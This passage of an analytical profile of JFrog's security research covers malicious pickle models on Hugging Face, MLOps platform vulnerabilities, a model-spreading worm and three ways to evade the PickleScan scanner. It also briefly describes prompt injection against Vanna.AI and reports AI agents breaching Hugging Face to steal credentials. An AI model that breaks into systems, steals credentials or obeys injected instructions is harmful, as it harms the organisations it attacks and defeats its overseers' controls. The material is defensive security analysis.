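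This is reasonable, but the incidents call for different repairs. PHP needed a patch, which did not exist until the day after the leak. After a theft of secrets, customers have to replace passwords and tokens, and the failure of a certificate authority means replacing certificates. A company that installs updates well could still struggle with the last two. A company also has to know which of its systems are affected before it can repair them, so better intelligence would still have helped.

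Not every flaw deserves this urgency. In Between The Hacks' *Black October and Cybersecurity's Urgency Problem* (2026), the security blogger Chuck Davis accepted that the PHP flaws deserved serious attention, but objected to treating every critical flaw as an emergency for every organisation. Menashe made a similar complaint about inflated scores in 2025. His two positions are compatible if only a small share of flaws is fast-tracked, and the conditions his team records for each CVE are one way to choose them.

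JFrog makes money from both parts of this advice. It sells tools that identify flaws customers can ignore. In early November 2026, JFrog (2026) announced "Universal Zero-Touch Remediation", a service that brings in fixes from Red Hat, Broadcom and other suppliers. The announcement presents it as a way to meet the demand for repairs within hours. *Why Self-Healing Is the Only Way to Secure at Frontier AI Speed*, a JFrog post promoting automated fixing, uses almost the same phrase as Menashe about a window shrinking from weeks to hours. In a May 2026 JFrog press release, Menashe called automated governance built into a platform "no longer optional".

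Other vendors do the same. Anchore, which sells software for managing component lists, concluded from the same events in *Black October 2026* (2026) that customers need such lists. The experiments on Firefox and the attacks on Artifactory support Menashe's warning about speed, regardless of who profits from it. His employer's interest is a better reason to be cautious about the remedy than about the warning, since a company can also patch faster with its existing tools and a clear list of what it runs.

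The advice can also conflict with another JFrog recommendation. In *Frog Proof Security*, a set of JFrog sales slides, Levy advises customers to block packages until they reach a certain age, because attackers take advantage of new packages. That would have stopped the altered LiteLLM versions, which were online for only three hours. But a security fix is also a new package, so a customer who follows both recommendations needs a reliable way to let genuine fixes through early.

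## Security of machine-learning models and platforms

Developers download trained machine-learning models from Hugging Face, the largest public model hub, much as they download packages from PyPI, and anyone can upload one. Besides the numbers that training produces, many model files can contain instructions that run on the computer of whoever opens them, so Menashe's division scans models as well as packages.

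### How a model file can run code

A trained model starts as objects in a program's memory, and Python's standard format for saving such objects is pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the objects. Where plain data cannot describe an object, the file can name a function and its inputs, and Python calls that function during loading. Because pickle does not limit the file to harmless functions, an attacker can name one that runs system commands, and the victim's computer runs them as soon as the victim loads the model.

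PyTorch, one of the most popular libraries for building models, saves them with pickle by default. Keras, another library, has a different weakness because it lets authors put their own code into one of a model's layers. Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face developed, avoids the problem because its files hold the numbers and a description of how to arrange them, but no instructions. The loading program therefore has no reason to call a function that the file names.

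### The malicious models of early 2024

In early 2024 the team reported about 100 models on Hugging Face that ran hidden code. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* credits the research team as a whole and is not among the posts on Menashe's author page. The team had built a system that checked new models several times a day, mainly PyTorch and Keras models. About 95% of the flagged models used PyTorch, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*.

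The total greatly overstates the number of attacks. JFrog described the payloads as real and harmful and said it had excluded false positives, but acknowledged in the same post that most were attempts by researchers or bounty hunters to prove that code would run, for instance by opening the calculator. JFrog told reporters that only 10 were "truly malicious", according to Ars Technica's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (2024). JFrog's own researchers had also uploaded a test model, which got past Hugging Face's scanner.

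Even in the most alarming case, the intent was unclear. A model called goober2 opened a reverse shell, making the victim's computer connect to an outside server and take commands from it. The server's address belonged to a South Korean research network, so researchers may have been behind the model. A nearly identical model connected to a data centre instead, and that model's page told people not to download it. The team then let a decoy machine full of fake passwords connect to the attacker's server. Nobody sent a command, and the connection ended after a day.

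The security company ReversingLabs also found two models on the hub that opened reverse shells, according to heise online's *Hugging Face*.

### The Black Hat talk

In his slides for the August 2024 Black Hat conference, *From MLOps to MLOops*, Menashe moved from model files to MLOps platforms, the software an organisation uses to train, store, track and serve its models. He introduced himself as a "Full-time CVSS assigner" and credited the research to Ori Hollander, Natan Nehorai and Uriya Yavnieli. JFrog lists the accompanying post under Menashe's name, but Plushcap's *From MLOps to MLOops* page names Hollander as the author. Menashe presented the work and led the division, but the findings seem to be largely his colleagues'.

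The team studied six popular open-source platforms and disclosed more than 20 CVEs. Mitchell (2024) reported in *JFrog exposes vulnerabilities in machine learning platforms* that JFrog described them as the first vulnerabilities identified in machine-learning models. That claim is hard to reconcile with JFrog's *From MLOps to MLOops* (2024), which calls malicious models probably the best-known risk of their kind. Menashe's statements about AI, here and later, concern how attackers exploit models and the software around them. He does not discuss whether a model might itself pursue the wrong goals.

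The post divides the problems into inherent vulnerabilities, which come from how a format or process is meant to work, and implementation vulnerabilities, which are ordinary programming errors. The team considers inherent vulnerabilities scarier because they normally get no CVE or patch, so users may not know about them.

Hugging Face's library for loading datasets had an inherent risk. A dataset on the hub could include a Python script with the same name as its repository, and the library ran that script by default. The feature worked as designed, but users who thought they were only downloading data were also running a stranger's program. In June 2024 Hugging Face released version 2.20.0, which runs such scripts only if the user explicitly allows it. Maintainers can therefore sometimes remove an inherent risk, but users then have to change their code.

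The team's example of a programming error was CVE-2024-27132 in MLflow, a platform for tracking and storing models. MLflow can run a "recipe", a settings file that lists the steps for building a model. When a step failed, MLflow showed an error message that could include unfiltered text from the recipe, so an attacker could hide a script in a recipe and have it run in the browser of anyone who viewed the message.

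Such a script can normally do little outside the web page. Many data scientists, however, use MLflow inside JupyterLab, a browser-based notebook for writing and running Python. JupyterLab doesn't isolate a program's output from the notebook's controls, so the script could operate the notebook and run Python on the machine behind it. A patch could fix MLflow's error, but JupyterLab's behaviour is part of its design. The team concluded that researchers should treat every flaw of this type in a machine-learning library as a possible way to run code.

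Missing logins are harder to classify. By default, Seldon Core, MLRun and Metaflow let anyone on the same network run code, which JFrog counts as an implementation flaw. The maintainers of Ray, a similar platform, disputed a CVE for the same problem because their documentation says that Ray should run only in a strictly controlled network. JFrog called this requirement unreasonable and pointed to research by the security company Oligo, which found that attackers had already exploited thousands of Ray servers despite the warning.

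### From one component to the next

Menashe also demonstrated a "worm" that spreads through models. An attacker uploads an attractive model containing hidden code to a public hub, and a data scientist loads it at work. The code finds the password for the company's private model registry, which data scientists often keep on their machines. The attacker uses the password to add the same code to the models in the registry. Colleagues and servers regularly fetch the latest versions, and each machine that loads one becomes infected.

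Attackers can also target servers that run models for other people. If a model format can run code, anyone who can upload a model in that format can run code on the server. Platforms limit the damage by running models in containers, which are meant to keep programs apart. KServe isolated each model, so the team would have needed a further flaw, for example in the operating system, to reach the others. Seldon Core put all models into the same container, so a malicious model could steal the others or change their answers.

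The worm needs an unsafe format, a stored password and a registry that lets the password's owner overwrite other people's models, so removing any one of these stops it from spreading. Part of this route has since appeared in a real intrusion, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that they uploaded a malicious dataset, exploited flaws in the system that processed it, gained wider access and stole internal credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered public models, the step that would have spread the infection.

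The post advises companies to prevent such attacks by switching off platform features they do not need, running the others in separate containers, and requiring a login. It also recommends using formats such as Safetensors, scanning models in riskier formats, and warning staff about untrusted models and datasets. The team also released XSSGuard, a free JupyterLab extension that isolates a program's output from the notebook.

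### Twenty-two flaws in fifteen projects

The team then looked for errors across a wider range of machine-learning software and disclosed 22 vulnerabilities in 15 projects. The first part of JFrog's *Machine Learning Bug Bonanza* (2024) covers services:

- Weave, a tool for tracking language-model applications, let an ordinary user read any file on the server, including one with administrators' keys.
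- ZenML Cloud let a user with permission only to view a project create an administrator role for it.
- Deep Lake, a database for AI, put the name of a requested dataset into a system command without checking it. This is command injection, which Menashe knew well from embedded devices.
- Mage AI, which moves and transforms data, could give a deleted user a command line on the server for up to 30 days.

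Vanna.AI had a flaw specific to language models. The library turns questions in plain English into database queries, then has a language model write the code for a chart and runs that code. Its developers gave the model instructions meant to constrain the output, but the model receives those instructions and the user's question as one text, so a question could be worded to override the instructions and make the model write harmful code. Rewording the instructions would not reliably prevent this, so the library has to stop running the model's code where it can do damage.

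In the second part, JFrog turned to the programs that data scientists run on their own machines, and to file formats considered safe. A safe format limits what a file is supposed to contain, but the program that opens it still has to unpack archives, read names and sizes, and decide where to store things. An error in any of these steps can let an attacker in. The DNS flaw in NicheStack was the same kind of error, since a DNS reply is only data.

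MLeap, which helps developers run models on different systems, unpacked compressed models without checking where each file would go, so a malicious archive could overwrite files elsewhere on the disk. PyTorch offered a restricted loading mode that accepts only harmless types of data, and made it the default in version 2.6. The team found that a model in TorchScript, a format for models saved as small programs, could still overwrite files if a user loaded it in this mode and then ran it.

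The post concludes that people should "never load untrusted ML models", even in Safetensors. The principle is right, but none of the flaws the post describes was in Safetensors or a program that loads it. The post also gives TensorFlow's SavedModel as an example of a "safe" format, although the early-2024 post had named it among the formats most likely to run malicious code. Later evidence supports the principle. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, found serious flaws in model-loading code from NVIDIA and Salesforce, which both companies fixed. Preferring Safetensors is still good advice because it removes the easiest attack.

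### Immature, or only recently examined?

Menashe's team expected many more such flaws because the field is immature. The oldest open-source MLOps platforms were about five years old in 2024, and AI experts are usually not security experts. As evidence, the team compared MLflow with Jenkins, an older program that automates software building and testing. Over two years, MLflow had 15 critical CVEs and Jenkins had two.

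However, a CVE count depends on how hard people look as well as on how many flaws exist. *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories* (Ayala and Garcia, 2025) describes how specialized platforms such as Huntr had recently begun to pay for flaws found in open-source AI software. When paid researchers turn to a neglected project, they find years of accumulated mistakes in a short time. Jenkins had probably already been through that stage. JFrog's total of 22 has a similar limit, because the team did not compare it with the results of an equally thorough search of older software.

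Age is a poor guide in any case, since NicheStack was decades old and still full of familiar mistakes.

The kind of flaw supports Menashe's explanation better than the number of flaws does. Developers with security training know not to let anyone on the network run code without logging in, or to paste a user's text into a system command. Hugging Face's chief technology officer, Julien Chaumond, made a similar point in DEVOPSdigest's *JFrog Integrates with Hugging Face*, saying that AI was long a field for researchers and its security practices were "quite basic". Inexperience probably explains why developers made these mistakes, and late scrutiny why so many surfaced at once. Reports should fall as researchers exhaust the easy flaws if scrutiny is the larger factor, but new code will keep producing such flaws if inexperience is.

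### Scanning models and evading the scanner

In March 2025 JFrog began scanning all models on Hugging Face and showing the results on the site. Asaf Karas, Menashe's former colleague at Vdoo, said in a JFrog press release that the two companies had worked together since 2023. JFrog reported that in its own evaluation, its scanner eliminated more than 96% of other scanners' false alarms and caught 25 malicious models that they had missed.

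Hugging Face also uses PickleScan, a free tool that the Black Hat post had recommended. It reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them and compares the functions they call with a list of dangerous ones. In December 2025, JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* described three ways to bypass it. PickleScan identified a file's type partly by its extension, while PyTorch used the contents, so a renamed file could make the scan fail and still load. A wrong checksum in a compressed model also stopped the scanner but not PyTorch. Finally, the list of dangerous functions required exact names, so a related function from the same Python module was labelled "suspicious" rather than "dangerous".

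A scanner like this works only if it reads a file exactly as the program that loads it does. The team reported the flaws on 29 June, and PickleScan's maintainer fixed them by 2 September. All three have a severity of 9.3, including the one where the scanner still gave a warning. That score is somewhat at odds with Menashe's complaint that year about inflated scores.

JFrog, which sells its own scanning, still prefers a list of forbidden functions to a list of permitted ones. It argues that strict permission lists slow developers down and tempt them to bypass the check. But attackers can evade a list of forbidden functions by finding a dangerous one that it doesn't yet include. JFrog's more useful recommendation is to remove any model whose scan fails for any reason. That rule alone would have stopped the renamed file and the damaged archive.

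### LiteLLM and the figures for 2026

On 24 March 2026, attackers altered LiteLLM, an ordinary Python package, so scanning models would not have prevented the attack. In JFrog's analysis, *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026) traced the attack to an earlier break-in at Trivy, a free security scanner that many companies run automatically when they build software. LiteLLM had more than 95 million downloads a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise*. The malware collected passwords and keys and tried to spread to other machines.

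JFrog's *From Shai-Hulud to LiteLLM* (2026) presented the case as a sign that attackers were now targeting AI agents. Trend Micro disagreed, saying that the campaign was not aimed at AI in particular and had reached LiteLLM through developers' tools. The order of events favours Trend Micro's view. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the attack to a campaign that began with Trivy on 19 March and moved through npm packages. Three days after LiteLLM, the attackers altered a package for Telnyx. LiteLLM was still valuable to the attackers because it connects to many AI services and holds the keys to all of them.

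JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026) reports 495 malicious models on Hugging Face, about one for every 2,800 models users added in 2025. JFrog had earlier found 400 among more than a million models, according to Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*. JFrog also counted 171,592 malicious packages on npm in 2025, so attackers who use registries still overwhelmingly choose ordinary packages over models. JFrog says the 495 models carry live payloads, but it had described the 100 models from 2024 in similar terms, and most of those were tests.

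The report also draws on a survey of 1,508 professionals, which found that 53% of organisations run AI models themselves and 97% claim to use only certified models or otherwise control which ones they use. JFrog argues that the malicious models cast doubt on the 97% figure, but this does not follow, because a company can take models from Hugging Face and check them first. A fair test would be to count how many of these companies had loaded a malicious model.

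In the report's press release, which CIO Influence reprinted, Menashe said that "the industry is operating with a false sense of security". He saw attackers who take over developers' tools and automated build systems as the real threat. The break-in at Trivy, which led to the one at LiteLLM, supports this view better than the number of malicious models does.
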